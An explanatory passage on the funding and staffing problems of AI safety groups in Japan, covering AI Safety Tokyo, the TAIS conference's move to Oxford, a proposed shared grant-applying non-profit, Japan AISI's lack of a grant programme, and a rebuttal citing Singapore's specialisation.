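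The group's members' page lists Koskinen, who was a volunteer director by 2026, as a software engineer at Reaktor Japan, one of the partners in the 2024 conference. Koskinen writes in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* (2026) that the group has six board members and almost no budget, and can't expand without money. He believes Tokyo lost TAIS because the conference had gone well enough for Noeon to win over partners in Oxford, while the safety groups in Tokyo couldn't afford to keep it.

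A year earlier, in its 2025 update, AI Safety Tokyo had instead said that it lacked people with time and energy for big projects more than it lacked money, though it added that money can buy people's time. With a full-time employee, it could have run training camps and retreats or managed research projects. It was also looking for sponsors and partners for TAIS 2026. It had never received money from Open Philanthropy, although the funder's website mentioned the group as the kind of work it might support.

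The two accounts are closer than they look, because a salary would have solved both problems. According to Conjecture's record of the 2023 conference, organising it took half of one operations employee's time and a tenth of another's for three months. That is nearly two months of full-time work, which is a lot to ask of volunteers with other jobs.

Still, Koskinen leaves out a simpler part of the explanation, which is that Noeon had reasons to go to Britain unrelated to funding in Japan. Noeon had sponsored the first conference, and both listed hosts of the second appear as Noeon staff on the members' page. By 2026 one of those hosts had moved to the UK and Noeon had a company there. Even so, a paid organiser in Tokyo might have kept the conference in the city or started another.

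Koskinen calls himself an interested party, and his figures are estimates. He says AI safety groups in Japan need about $2.1 million more to raise the number of full-time posts from 2.5 to 44 in 2027. That is about $51,000 for each new post. He puts the cost of employing a mid-career researcher at $60,000, so the plan seems to depend on some cheaper hires. People close to him made 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and received only tiny sums for venue fees.

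One obstacle is the work of applying, since a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours to get. Koskinen wants to set up a non-profit that would apply on everyone's behalf and pass the money on. For 20 people each seeking money from five funders, this would cut the number of applications from 100 to 25, with 20 going to the non-profit and five to the funders.

Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, is the obvious local source of money. It has a budget of about $56 million but no grant programme, and Koskinen doubts that it could fund small non-profits even if its staff wanted to. In 2025 Rogers listed joint events with the institute as progress because they put the group in touch with regulators, but Koskinen says the relationship hasn't gone much further than events.

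A research engineer at a Tokyo AI governance company replied in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* (2026) that money would change nothing until Japan decided what it wanted to be good at. The engineer's model is Singapore, which chose to specialise in testing and verifying AI systems. FAR.AI, whose Adam Gleave had led a workshop at TAIS 2025, opened its first international office in Singapore in July 2026, though the engineer admits that the strategy may not have caused this. A clear specialism might well help Japan attract researchers, but "nothing" is too strong, because Koskinen knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan, worked on AI safety for six months and left the field for lack of funding.
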